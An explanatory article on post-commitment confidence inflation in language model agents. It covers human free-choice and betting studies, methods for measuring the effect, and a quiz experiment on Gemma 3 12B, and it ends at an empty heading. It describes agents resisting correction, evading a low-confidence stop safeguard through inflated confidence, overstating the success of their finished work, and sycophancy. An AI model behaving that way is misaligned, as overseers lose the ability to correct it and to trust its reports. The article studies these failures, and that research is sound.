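# Post-commitment confidence inflation in language model agents

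## What is post-commitment confidence inflation?

Post-commitment confidence inflation is a rise in confidence that comes from having made a choice rather than from anything learned since. Psychologists have long described a similar effect in people, who often rate an option more highly once they have picked it. Language model agents, programs that carry out long tasks by making one decision after another, might show it too.

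Suppose a company asks a coding agent to move its customer records to a new database. The agent draws up two plans. Plan A copies everything in one night. Plan B runs the old and new databases side by side and moves the records table by table. An engineer asks how likely each plan is to work, and the agent answers 62% for plan A and 60% for plan B. It picks plan A, creates a few files and writes the first script. The engineer asks again before anyone has run a test or moved a record, and the agent now gives plan A an 85% chance.

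The agent makes a commitment when it picks plan A and writes the script. A commitment is an answer, choice or action that stays on record and that later steps build on. The rise in confidence from 62% to 85% matters because the engineer may raise a modest doubt, which would be enough to send the agent back to plan B at 62% but might not be at 85%.

### Agents, contexts and turns

A language model takes in text and computes the probability of every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The text it works from at any moment is its context. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a language model "autonomously using tools in a loop", where a tool may be a search engine, a file editor or a command line. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) describes a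 version of this loop in which the model writes a thought and then an action, and receives an observation with the action's result. The model then writes its next thought based on the instructions, the question and all the earlier steps.

Chat models work on text that special markers divide into turns. User turns contain what a person, or a program acting for the person, sends in, and assistant turns contain what the model writes. The model keeps no separate memory of the exchange. By default, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a developer sends the full conversation history with every request, and the model's earlier tool calls must be sent back unchanged. So when the engineer asks about plan A for the second time, the choice of plan A and the new script are already in the context, in assistant turns, and the model's reply depends on them.

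In a long task, tool results, the model's reasoning and user messages eventually exceed what the context can hold, as He (2026) describes in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then has the model summarise its own history. According to Anthropic, the summary keeps architectural decisions and unresolved bugs but drops redundant tool output. A decision such as plan A can therefore remain in the context after some of the evidence for or against it has been removed.

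Developers can also write the earlier assistant messages themselves, which lets experimenters delete a commitment from the record, forge one, or move it. For example, in *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) ask a model how risky or correct an action is, keeping the action's wording identical across conditions. The action appears in a user turn of a new conversation in one condition, and in a previous assistant turn in another, as though the model had just taken it.

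### Two measures of confidence

Confidence here means the probability a model assigns to its answer being right or its plan succeeding. The simplest way to find it is to ask the model, and the response, such as "85%" or "fairly sure", is its stated confidence.

Token-probability confidence comes from the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens in its reply. If a question offers options a and b, and the model gives the token "b" a probability of 0.75, its token-probability confidence in b is 0.75. No single token represents a plan, but an experimenter can show the model the plan, ask whether it will work, and read the probability of the word "True", a method called P(True). Companies often withhold token probabilities for their commercial models, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *ConfidenceBench*, so outsiders can usually get only stated confidence from those models.

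A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.7 are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that calibration is a property of many answers taken together. It does not show which of them are wrong.

Raw token probabilities can be badly calibrated, and researchers often rescale them. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, take the model's raw score $x_i$ for each option, divide it by a constant $\tau$, and only then turn the scores into probabilities:

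$$\text{confidence}_i = \frac{e^{x_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{x_j/\tau}}$$

For Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, the best constant was 3.3, which is a large correction. On a two-option question, rescaling by this constant lowers a confidence of 97% to 75%.

A model's token probabilities and its stated confidence can differ on the same answer, and either can be well calibrated when the other is not. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence predicts whether a model will stand by an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. The coding agent's 85% might therefore reflect a greater readiness to continue, with little change in its token probabilities.

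Token probabilities depend heavily on the preceding text. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured the token scores of answers from five open models after different prompts. The score averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. A study that used different prompts for its "before" and "after" readings could therefore find a large effect that came from the wording alone.

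### Holding the evidence fixed

The size of the effect is a subtraction:

$$\text{inflation} = c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}, \quad \text{with the evidence held fixed}$$

It is difficult to isolate the effect of commitment because a conversation that contains a commitment is also longer than one that does not, and length alone can change stated confidence. In the dialogues of *Not One Belief* (2026), stated confidence shifted with the depth of the conversation rather than with evidence, mostly in a single model, Qwen2.5-7B, while P(True) barely changed when the experimenters only repeated the question. Praise from a user can also affect confidence, because models tend to agree with the people they talk to (sycophancy). *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) guards against sycophancy by using follow-up questions that ask for elaboration without expressing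 agreement or disagreement.

The cleanest comparison is between two conversations that differ only in the commitment. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues came close to this. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a given city and recorded its token-probability confidence in the answer it gave. A second prompt then invited the model to answer again, with its first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". When the prompt offered no advice, the average gap between initial and final confidence was 0.001 if the first answer was hidden, but final confidence was 0.21 too high if it was visible.

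Researchers can't run this control on people, because people remember what they chose. That memory complicates the free-choice paradigm, the standard human experiment, in which subjects rate some options, choose between two of them and rate them again. The result shows that a visible past answer can raise a model's confidence by itself. But the model had committed to a one-letter answer to a quiz question, and the second prompt followed immediately, so the result doesn't show how much confidence would rise after three hours of work on a database.

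The "before" reading is also best taken after the agent has finished reasoning and just before it acts, because its confidence can rise during the reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed an open model, gpt-oss-20b, through a small maze drawn in text, interrupting its written reasoning at many points and forcing it to choose a move. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. The probability of the move that the model finally made averaged 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter, all before it had acted. Comparing confidence after the act with a reading from the start of the reasoning would therefore wrongly attribute this rise to commitment. The halfway figure comes from one model choosing among four directions and may well differ for an agent weighing two migration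 plans, but the time of measurement still has to be fixed.

### Bayes' rule and resistance to correction

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which confidence should move when evidence arrives. Take a question with two options. A model has confidence $p$ in option b, and an adviser who is right with probability $r$ recommends option a. The model's new confidence in b should be

$$p' = \frac{p\,(1-r)}{p\,(1-r) + (1-p)\,r}$$

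The numerator is the chance that b is right and the adviser is wrong. The denominator adds to this the chance that b is wrong and the adviser is right. An ideal Bayesian observer is a reasoner that follows the rule exactly, and researchers use it as a standard of comparison.

If the model's confidence is 0.75 and the adviser is right 70% of the time, the rule gives 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.175), or about 0.56, so the model should now be close to undecided.

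If a commitment first raises confidence by 0.21, the average increase that Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues measured, confidence is 0.96 when the same advice arrives. The rule then gives 0.288 / (0.288 + 0.028), or about 0.91. Confidence falls by only about 0.05, even though the model weighs the advice correctly.

In a two-option question, the rule implies that contrary advice should reverse a choice only if the adviser's reliability exceeds the model's confidence. At a confidence of 0.75, anyone who is right more than 75% of the time can reverse the model's choice. At 0.96, the adviser has to be right more than 96% of the time, and few human reviewers are. Inflation alone can therefore block a correction, and it can also keep a safeguard from triggering. If the company has set its agent to stop and ask for help whenever confidence drops below 0.6, contrary advice from the 70% adviser triggers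 the stop when the model starts at 0.75 but not when it starts at 0.96.

Resistance to correction is separate from inflation. It means adjusting one's confidence less than the reliability of the correction warrants, given how confident one was when the correction arrived. The model that went from 0.96 to 0.91 showed no resistance. A model that stayed at 0.75 after making its choice, then dropped only to 0.72 on hearing the 70% adviser, would show resistance without inflation. Both models look stubborn to the engineer, but the first probably needs to make a fresh estimate without seeing its earlier choice, while the second probably needs to give advice its proper weight.

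A model can have inflated confidence in its answer and still overreact to contrary advice. Kumaran and colleagues found that when Gemma's first answer was hidden, contrary advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. When the answer was visible, the figure was still 2.0, even after they subtracted the confidence boost from seeing it. Yet making the answer visible cut the share of cases in which Gemma gave way to contrary advice from 85% to 39%.

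Probability theory also explains why the rise counts as an error in the first place. A Bayesian reasoner cannot expect to become more confident, because possible good news and possible bad news balance out, and the average of its future beliefs equals its present belief. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use this principle to test language models:

$$E[\Delta b \mid b_{\text{prior}} = p] = 0$$

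Here $b$ is the belief and $\Delta b$ is its change. If anyone could predict that picking plan A would raise the coding agent's confidence from 62% to 85% without the agent learning anything, at least one of the two numbers was wrong. This assumes that the record of the choice tells the agent nothing new. Their score is narrower and measures what they call belief entrenchment, the tendency of beliefs to move further in the direction they already lean. A commitment that added the same amount to every belief would violate the principle but leave the score at zero.

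### What can look like inflation

General overconfidence is the most obvious candidate. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) define it as the average estimate of success minus the true success rate. On 100 software tasks, reviewers built on GPT-5.2-Codex gave finished work an average 73% chance of being correct, but only 35% of it was correct. Such a gap may exist before the agent has done anything. The paper opens with a case that resembles the database story. The estimated chance of success rose from 72% before the work to 78% during it and 92% at the end, and then the patch failed. But each estimate came from a separate assessor with more to look at than the last, so we can't tell whether the commitment or the new material raised the estimates. The case was also not typical, since estimates made during a task fell more often than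 they rose.

A model does not have to be overconfident to show inflation. When ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, Claude Opus 4.6 stated less confidence than its accuracy justified in all four question categories. Suppose such a model gives a plan a 50% chance of success when plans of that kind succeed 70% of the time, then raises its estimate to 65% once it has started. The increase is inflation even though it brings the estimate closer to the true rate, and a calibration score taken at the end would improve.

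*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) avoids the problem by showing six open models the same answers in an assistant turn and in a user turn. Any overconfidence that applies equally to both turns cancels out in the comparison. Confidence was higher in the assistant turn by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on how the models were asked. The study put every answer option in the assistant turn, including ones the model would not have picked, so the comparison measures the effect of appearing to have written an answer more than the effect of choosing it.

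An agent's confidence can also rise because it has new evidence. Suppose the coding agent tries plan A on a copy of the data, and such a trial passes 90% of the time when a plan is sound and 40% of the time when it is not. A pass should raise the agent's confidence from 62% to about 79%. The agent in the story went higher than that without running the trial. In long tasks, the effects of commitment and evidence are mixed, because almost every action returns some result. The results also depend on the choice. Mehta and Datta observe that a wrong early decision can steer every later tool call. The agent may therefore gather plenty of evidence about plan A and none about plan B. Mainly for this reason, most of the clean evidence on confidence inflation comes from short tests.

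Finally, an agent may stay with a plan because changing it would be disruptive. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when that is the best policy. An agent whose plan has broken can repair it, make a new one or give up. The model applies a penalty for each action that a revision changes, because supervisors may have approved the old plan and other agents may be relying on it. As an invented example, suppose a new plan is worth 100, minus 3 for making it, and changes 12 actions, while a repaired plan is worth 92, minus 1 for the repair, and changes 2. With a penalty of 1 per changed action, repair scores 89 and replanning scores 85, so the agent should repair the old plan even though the new one is worth more. Without the penalty, replanning wins by 97 to 91.

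By that calculation, an agent can be right to continue a plan it would never choose if it were starting over, without holding any mistaken belief. Continuing is therefore poor evidence of inflation, and the engineer learns more by asking the agent how likely the current plan is to work. An agent that continues only because switching would take extra work can answer 40% and still have good reason to go on.

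## What did the free-choice experiments find in people?

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how making a choice affects people's opinions. In the free-choice paradigm, subjects rate several items, choose between two of them, and then rate them again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's rating falls. For about fifty years, most researchers took this as evidence that choosing changes what people like. In 2010, a critique showed that the standard experiment can produce the same result even when nobody's preferences change. Most experiments that avoid this flaw still find an effect. Tests on language models can have the same flaw.

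### Brehm's experiment

In *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*, Brehm (1956) tested 225 women students at the University of Minnesota, who thought they were doing market research for several manufacturers. Each student looked over eight products worth roughly $15 to $30, including a toaster, a desk lamp, a stopwatch and a portable radio. She then marked how desirable she found each one on a line from 1 to 8.

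The experimenter then told her that she could keep one product as payment, but that she had to pick from a pair drawn at random. He pretended to look the pair up on a schedule, but actually chose it using her own ratings. One product always had a fairly high rating, about 5, 6 or 7. The other was rated about one point lower for a hard choice, and two or three points lower for an easy one. Once she had chosen, he put the product back in its box, tied the box with string and placed it with her belongings, so she would believe it was hers. Later, with all the products out of sight, she rated the eight again. This time he gave her the rating scales one at a time, which made it harder to remember and copy her earlier marks.

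The result of interest is the spreading of alternatives, or spread, which is the amount by which the gap between the chosen and the rejected item grows:

$$\text{spread} = \left(r^{\text{after}}_{\text{chosen}} - r^{\text{after}}_{\text{rejected}}\right) - \left(r^{\text{before}}_{\text{chosen}} - r^{\text{before}}_{\text{rejected}}\right)$$

After a hard choice, the chosen product's rating rose by an average of 0.26 points and the rejected one's fell by 0.66. This spread of 0.92 points nearly doubled the gap between them, which had been about one point. After an easy choice, the spread was 0.62. Brehm had already adjusted these figures for regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low ratings to move back towards the average when people rate again.

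Brehm predicted more spreading after hard choices than after easy ones. The spread was 0.92 after a hard choice and 0.62 after an easy one, but the difference was not statistically significant. The difference was significant among other students, who read a short report giving a few good and bad points about each of the two products before rating again. Their spread was 0.79 after a hard choice and 0.11 after an easy one.

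People may also come to like a thing more because they own it. To check this, Brehm gave 30 students a product without letting them choose. Their rating of it did not change once he had adjusted for regression. So the rise in a chosen product's rating seems to require a choice. Ownership also can't explain why the rejected product's rating fell.

Another 30 students were mistakenly given a choice between two similar things, such as the toaster and the coffee-maker. They showed little or no spreading. Brehm took this as a sign that the effect depends on what a person gives up by choosing, because when two things are similar, the rejected one has less to offer that the chosen one lacks. But only 11 of these students had faced a hard choice, so the result is suggestive at best.

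### Bettors at the racetrack

The human result closest to confidence inflation comes from a 1968 study by Knox and Inkster. They asked people at a racetrack to estimate the chance that their horse would win, whereas Brehm's students rated how much they wanted a toaster. People who had just placed a bet gave more optimistic estimates than people who were about to place one, according to *The effects of coherence-based reasoning on betting decisions* (Brownstein, 2003).

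Other researchers have found the same difference. In *Importance of Decision and Postdecision Dissonance*, Stevick, Martin and Showalter (1991) questioned 129 bettors at a track in Charleston, West Virginia, shortly before or immediately after they bet, and those who had already bet were again more confident. The size of the bet made no significant difference, although the theory behind the study predicted a larger effect for more important choices. *Postdecision Dissonance at the Fair* (Walker, Arrowood and Younger, 1977) found the same effect in visitors to the Canadian National Exhibition, who were interviewed just before or just after they agreed to play a game of chance. A player has nothing to learn about a game of pure chance between stepping up and paying, so new information is unlikely to explain the extra confidence.

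All three studies, though, asked different people before and after betting. If the most doubtful people walk away or switch horses just before they bet, those who have already bet will be more confident on average, even if no individual has become more confident. The results fit the idea that a commitment raises confidence, but they can't show how much any one bettor's confidence rose.

In Brownstein's own experiments, participants read about the horses in a simulated race, rated three times how likely each horse was to win, placed a bet, and then rated the horses again. Their confidence in the chosen horse rose before the bet, even among those who did not expect to bet, and rose again immediately after it. The rise before the bet was larger when the task was more important and when the participant knew more about betting on horses.

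Brownstein explains the early rise by coherence. A good fact about one horse makes its other good points seem more convincing and its rivals look worse, so a small early lead grows as the person keeps thinking. Part of the rise may also be due to chance. A person is likely to end up backing a horse whose ratings happened to go up, so the past ratings of chosen horses will tend to show a rise. Either way, a researcher who compares the first rating with the last will count the effects of thinking as effects of betting, which is the same problem as with the language model in the maze.

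### Dissonance and self-perception

Brehm, a student of Leon Festinger, designed his experiment to test Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. According to *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction*, the original theory was that people feel discomfort when two of their thoughts conflict, and that this discomfort pushes them to remove the conflict and avoid information that would make it worse.

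A student who takes the toaster knows that the radio had good points and the toaster has bad ones, and these thoughts conflict with her choice. She can't easily undo the choice, but she can decide that the radio was never much good. The more good points the rejected product has, the more thoughts conflict with the choice, which is why Brehm expected close choices to produce more spreading. Under the theory, choosing between two identical cars produces no dissonance, however hard the choice is, because the rejected car has nothing that the chosen one lacks.

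Daryl Bem's self-perception theory predicts the same spreading without assuming any discomfort. According to *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (Alós-Ferrer and Shi, 2015), Bem held that people learn what they prefer by observing their own choices. The student sees that she took the toaster and concludes that she must like toasters more than she thought.

The two theories have different implications for someone who wants to change her mind. Under dissonance theory she has a motive to avoid or dismiss bad news about the toaster, whereas under self-perception theory she has no such motive, and her choice is just one more piece of evidence added to what she already knew. Self-perception also requires only a record of the choice and the ability to draw a conclusion from it, both of which a language model has when its earlier answer is in the context.

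### The objection of Chen and Risen

Chen and Risen (2010), in *Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that a choice is also evidence of what the person already liked. If ratings measure liking imperfectly and people tend to choose what they like, the free-choice paradigm will produce spreading even when nobody's liking changes.

Suppose a man rates two posters, one of a harbour and one of a forest, and gives each a 5. His true liking is 5.5 for the harbour and 4.5 for the forest, but ratings contain some random error, which this time hid the difference. The experimenter sees two equal ratings and asks him to choose a poster. He has an 80% chance of choosing the harbour. Then he rates both again. His liking has not changed, so on average his new ratings are 5.5 for the harbour and 4.5 for the forest.

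If he took the harbour, the gap in favour of the chosen poster has gone from 0 to 1, a spread of +1. If he took the forest, the spread is −1. The average is

$$0.8 \times (+1) + 0.2 \times (-1) = 0.6$$

An experimenter who expected zero would report that choosing had moved the man's preferences by 0.6 points.

The argument depends only on ratings being noisy and choices partly following liking, and both conditions hold in practice. *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose* reports a correlation of 0.86 between participants' first and second ratings of the same items, which is high but leaves room for error. The first ratings predicted which item people would choose only about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

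Brehm's data show a sign of the same noise. He left 48 students out of the main analysis because they had chosen the product they had rated lower. He reported that including them would not have weakened his result, since their ratings had, if anything, also moved in favour of the product they chose. But the objection predicts that movement too. *On the Mathematics of the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Selinger and Tapp, 2018) gives the example of a person who ranks a toaster above a hairdryer and then takes the hairdryer. Because the ranking and the choice conflict, the best guess about the person's real liking lies somewhere between them. The next ranking should therefore shift towards the hairdryer even if choosing has no effect.

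Selinger and Tapp add that nobody noticed the flaw until psychologists simplified the experiment for monkeys and small children, who can't rank a long list of objects. In the monkey version, the mistake was equivalent to the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle in which a game-show host reveals information by choosing which door to open.

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, confirmed the argument with simulated participants whose preferences never changed. Each participant rated 80 items with some random error, chose between items with matching ratings, and rated them all again. Over 10,000 runs, the chosen items ended up with higher ratings than the rejected ones. Hard choices produced spreading, while easy choices produced almost none. Dissonance theory predicts this pattern, and many researchers had taken it as support for the theory. When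 both items were attractive, most of the spread came from a fall in the rejected item's rating. The same was true of Brehm's hard choices, which also involved products that the students liked.

The size of the artefact depends on where the noise occurs. Errors in the first rating increase it, because they let the experimenter pair items that the person actually likes by different amounts. Errors in the second rating tend to hide that difference, and errors in the choice weaken the link between choosing and liking. The objection therefore applies less to free-choice results from very careful raters or from people who choose almost at random.

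Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that the paradigm always produces positive spreading under a few reasonable assumptions. Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed that the proof is wrong by building a model that satisfies all of the assumptions but can produce no spreading, or even negative spreading. Regression to the mean can make the spread negative. Suppose someone first rates two items at 7 and 4, when the true values are 6.5 and 4.5, and always chooses the item they like better. If the second ratings match the true values, the gap shrinks from 3 points to 2, and the spread is −1.

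The theorem does hold when the two first ratings are identical, as they are in the poster example. Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that the paradigm is flawed, because a sound test should find no effect in people whose preferences never change. But they argue that the older literature is still informative. If the bias can go in either direction, dozens of experiments would be unlikely to all come out positive unless choosing had some real effect.

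This defence is weaker than it appears, because most experimenters deliberately picked items with similar ratings, and the bias is positive for those pairs. Alós-Ferrer and Shi also acknowledge that studies without positive spreading may have stayed unpublished, and they would not trust the sizes of the published effects. We can't tell from the old experiments how much, if anything, a choice adds to the spreading.

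### Experiments that avoid the artefact

Chen and Risen's own solution was a new kind of control group, which rates twice before choosing. The main group rates, chooses and rates again, as in Brehm's study. If preferences never change, the timing of the choice makes no difference, and both groups should show the same spread (0.6 in the poster example). Any extra spread in the main group would be an effect of having already chosen. When Chen and Risen ran the experiment, the main group's spread was only slightly larger, which Selinger and Tapp describe as weak support for dissonance theory.

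Selinger and Tapp propose designs that need no control group. In the simplest, every subject chooses between the same two objects, which the experimenter picks before anyone rates anything. If preferences are stable, the first and second ratings of these objects are two random draws from the same distribution, so swapping them can't change the average spread. Swapping them also reverses its sign, so the average spread must be zero.

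The problem in the poster example arose because the experimenter picked the two posters because their first ratings happened to match. If the pair had been fixed in advance, the first ratings would have averaged 5.5 and 4.5, like the second ones. The same problem arises in a test on a model if the experimenter searches a thousand questions for those where the model's first confidence was close to 50%, and then measures how far that confidence moves after an answer. Choosing questions this way selects for error in the first reading.

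*Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (Sharot and colleagues, 2010) removed the link between liking and choosing. Participants rated holiday destinations before and after a blind choice. They believed that they had chosen a destination, but the experimenter had settled the outcome beforehand, so the "choice" could not reflect what they liked. Their ratings still shifted in favour of the destination they thought they had picked, but did not shift when a computer openly made the decision. The effect therefore seems to depend on believing that one has chosen an option, not merely on ending up with it, which is consistent with the gifts in Brehm's study.

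Some people may object to a design that deceives participants. Two years later, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used a method in which the choices are real. The experimenter picks an item at random and pairs it with something the person dislikes, so the person will almost certainly choose it. The experimenter pairs a second random item with something the person loves, so the person will almost certainly reject it. The person chooses by preference, but chance determines which of the two random items is chosen and which is rejected. The researchers also found that choosing changes preferences.

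Johansson and colleagues (2013) asked participants to pick the more attractive of two faces, then led them to believe they had picked the other one. When the participants chose again later, they more often picked the face they had originally rejected, and they also rated it as more attractive when they saw it by itself. Their true preference was for the face they had first picked, so a better measurement of that preference can't explain the shift.

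### How much of the effect is left

In their meta-analysis *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled the experiments that avoid the artefact and reached the conclusion stated in the title. Izuma and Murayama had calculated a pooled effect from an earlier set of studies with corrected designs, though they found some of those studies not fully convincing. They recommended that researchers stop using the original design and retest the old findings.

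Other experiments clearly failed to find an effect. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports a large, preregistered online experiment on decisions under risk, where people weigh options with uncertain outcomes. It found no effect of merely having chosen. A coding agent picking between two migration plans is arguably closer to this situation than to a student picking a toaster, so the result should make us less confident that an effect on liking will carry over to estimates of success. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* criticises another common test, in which people are less likely to choose an item they rejected in the previous choice. Its own experiment explicitly asked participants to compare the items and also found no effect of choosing.

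Some of the remaining spreading may also come from thinking before the choice. Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, tested this with 178 people and 50 pairs of snacks. Everyone first rated the snacks one at a time. One group then chose between the two snacks in each pair by clicking on a picture. Another group saw both snacks together and rated each on its own scale, and the higher rating counted as the choice. These ratings were already further apart than the first ratings of the same snacks, so the spreading had happened by the time participants reported a choice.

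When everyone rated the snacks one at a time again at the end, the gap had shrunk but was still larger than it was originally. Larger spreading during the choice was associated with faster, more confident decisions that agreed better with people's ratings. Lee and Holyoak conclude that spreading helps people decide. In a related account, Lee and Daunizeau propose that people start with only a rough idea of how much they like each item, and that a close choice gives them a reason to work it out more precisely.

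If that account is right, much of the human effect is not an error. A person who has thought harder about two snacks has learned something, even without new facts, and should be surer than before. The blind-choice result is harder to explain this way, because the participants had no real choice to think through. The best reading of the human evidence is that believing one has made a choice can shift one's opinion a little, and that deliberation and noise in the ratings account for the rest of what psychologists measured. How much each contributes is still uncertain, and only the effect of believing one has chosen would count as inflation in a language model.

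### Copying a transcript at the moment of choice

Psychologists can't return a person to the moment before they chose a poster. They have to compare different people, as Knox and Inkster did, or ask the same person twice, in which case memory of the first answer can affect the second. With a language model, an experimenter can save the transcript just before the agent commits, make as many copies as needed, and continue each one differently. Every copy starts with the same instructions, evidence and reasoning.

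With the coding agent, the transcript would end after the agent has weighed plan A against plan B but before it has named one. An experimenter can then run four comparisons from that point and end each one by asking how likely plan A is to succeed.

| Comparison | What differs between the copies | Closest human experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Before against after commitment | The question comes just before the agent picks plan A, or just after | Knox and Inkster's bettors |
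| Own choice visible against hidden | The agent's choice stays in the transcript, or neutral text of the same length replaces it | Free-choice studies of patients with amnesia |
| Own choice against another's | The agent's turn contains the choice, or a colleague reports having made it | Staw's investment experiment, in which some participants inherited someone else's decision |
| Free against assigned choice | The agent picks a plan, or a coin toss picks it | Brehm's gifts and Sharot and colleagues' computer |

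No single comparison is enough. Confidence could rise after the choice because the conversation is longer, so the experimenter needs the copies with the choice hidden to test whether the rise depends on the choice itself. Those copies must also omit the first script, which makes it obvious which plan the agent picked. If confidence differs between the visible and hidden versions, the agent may favour its own choices, or it may trust any plan that somebody has selected. Comparing the agent's choice with a colleague's separates these explanations, but a colleague's choice is also a kind of advice and may raise confidence for good reasons. If so, the comparison will understate the effect of the agent's own choice.

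Using a coin toss to decide which copies continue with plan A and which with plan B deals with the problem Chen and Risen raised, because the plan in the transcript then contains no information about what the agent preferred. An ordinary instruction to use plan A could introduce another confound, since the agent might reasonably infer that the company has grounds for wanting it. The experimenter can also write the assigned plan into the agent's own turn as though the agent had picked it, roughly as Sharot and colleagues did with their participants. The agent's confidence in that plan then can't reflect any earlier liking for it.

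Using copies of the agent also reduces the random error behind the artefact. An agent that stated 62% confidence might have said 55% or 70% on another run, just as the man's ratings of the posters varied. The experimenter can ask 50 copies, none of which remembers the others' answers, and average the results. In the poster example, averaging enough repeated first ratings would have revealed the true values of 5.5 and 4.5 and removed the false spread of 0.6. Averaging doesn't remove errors caused by the wording of the question, so the wording must stay the same before and after. The "before" question should also go to separate copies, because an agent that has already written "62%" in the transcript may repeat the number later to stay consistent.

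The artefact can still return if the experimenter copies the transcript before the agent has thought about the plans. Suppose that in half of the copies the agent finds good arguments for plan A, reaches 75% confidence in it, and picks it. In the other half, it reaches only 49% confidence in plan A and picks plan B. The average confidence in plan A before the choice is 62%. If the copies that picked plan A still give 75% afterwards, choosing has added nothing, but an experimenter who compares their 75% with the overall 62% will report 13 points of inflation. The experimenter needs to compare each copy that chose plan A with its own confidence after reasoning but before choosing.

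If an agent is answering a quiz question, the experimenter only has to copy the transcript. An agent halfway through a migration has also changed files, started processes and moved records, and the experimenter has to copy those too. Otherwise the branches will overwrite each other's work, and a copy that isn't supposed to have chosen a plan yet will find the first script for plan A on the disk.

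## Does a model trust an answer more because it gave it?

In the most detailed test of this question, several language models became more confident in an answer when they could see that they had given it. They also lost too much confidence when an adviser disagreed with them. Kumaran and colleagues found both effects using short quizzes about the latitudes of cities and reported them in a July 2025 preprint. They later published the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, where they report both effects across different models and in both factual and reasoning questions. The figures below come from the preprint.

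### The two-turn quiz

In the first turn, the model answers a question such as the latitude of Ban Pa Sak, choosing between 16.8 and 25.3. One option is correct and the other is off by 50%. Gemma 3 12B, the study's main model, got about 76% of these questions right. The researchers measured its confidence from rescaled token probabilities and never asked it to state a number, so the transcript contains no earlier confidence estimate for the model to stay consistent with.

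In the second turn, the model sees the question again, with its first answer either shown underneath or replaced by "xx". A new message describes an adviser, another language model trained on the same data, whose answers are right 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 or 100% of the time. The adviser agrees with the first answer, picks the other option, or has its answer blanked out. The message then says that the model may change its first answer.

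The adviser was fictional, and the researchers made up its answers and accuracy to suit each condition. This doesn't undermine the experiment, because they were testing how the model used the information it was given. Two displays, three kinds of advice and six accuracies make 36 versions of the second turn, and the researchers ran Gemma 3 12B on 2,000 questions in each.

The baseline is the version with a hidden answer and blank advice. Its prompt contains no new information and omits the model's earlier answer, so a different answer can only come from random sampling or small differences in the prompt.

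### The effect of seeing the answer

Gemma 3 12B changed its first answer in 32.5% of cases when that answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. Most changes happened when the advice opposed the first answer. In those cases, Gemma switched 85.0% of the time with the answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. It never changed a visible answer when the advice agreed or was blank. The averages imply that it changed a hidden answer about one time in eight when the advice was blank.

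A model that can't see its first answer is answering the question again rather than changing its mind, and it sometimes picks the other option. The drop from one in eight to zero means that the model repeats its first answer when it can see it, even on questions where its answers would otherwise vary.

Confidence followed the same pattern. On average, seeing the answer raised confidence in it by 0.21, opposing advice lowered it by 0.48 and agreeing advice raised it by 0.09. Gemma was also less likely to switch when its initial confidence was high, so the token probabilities seem to measure something that guides its behaviour.

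### Comparison with an ideal observer

Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma's final confidence in each trial with the confidence that an ideal Bayesian observer would have. They grouped the trials into bins by this ideal confidence and averaged the gaps:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,(\text{observed}_m - \text{ideal}_m)$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of trials in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number. A positive over/underconfidence score means the model was too confident in its first answer, and a negative score means it was not confident enough. (The preprint's formula has the subtraction reversed, but its reported scores follow the order used here.) Errors in opposite directions cancel, so large mistakes on individual questions can occur despite a score near zero.

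| Advice | Answer hidden | Answer visible | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0.001 | 0.210 | 0.209 |
| Agreeing | 0.051 | 0.090 | 0.039 |
| Opposing | −0.300 | 0.086 | 0.386 |

Hiding the answer would not change what an ideal observer believes, so the last column gives the effect of visibility alone. The three differences average 0.21, which matches the overall rise in confidence, but they vary a lot. The effect is small under agreeing advice because confidence is already close to its maximum. If a model starts at 0.75 and a 90% adviser agrees with it, its confidence should rise to 0.96, which leaves almost no room for inflation. Confidence has much more room to rise under opposing advice, and there it is almost 0.39 higher when the model can see its answer.

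The blank row is the best evidence of post-commitment confidence inflation in the study, because Gemma received no new evidence in either case.

### Overreaction to opposing advice

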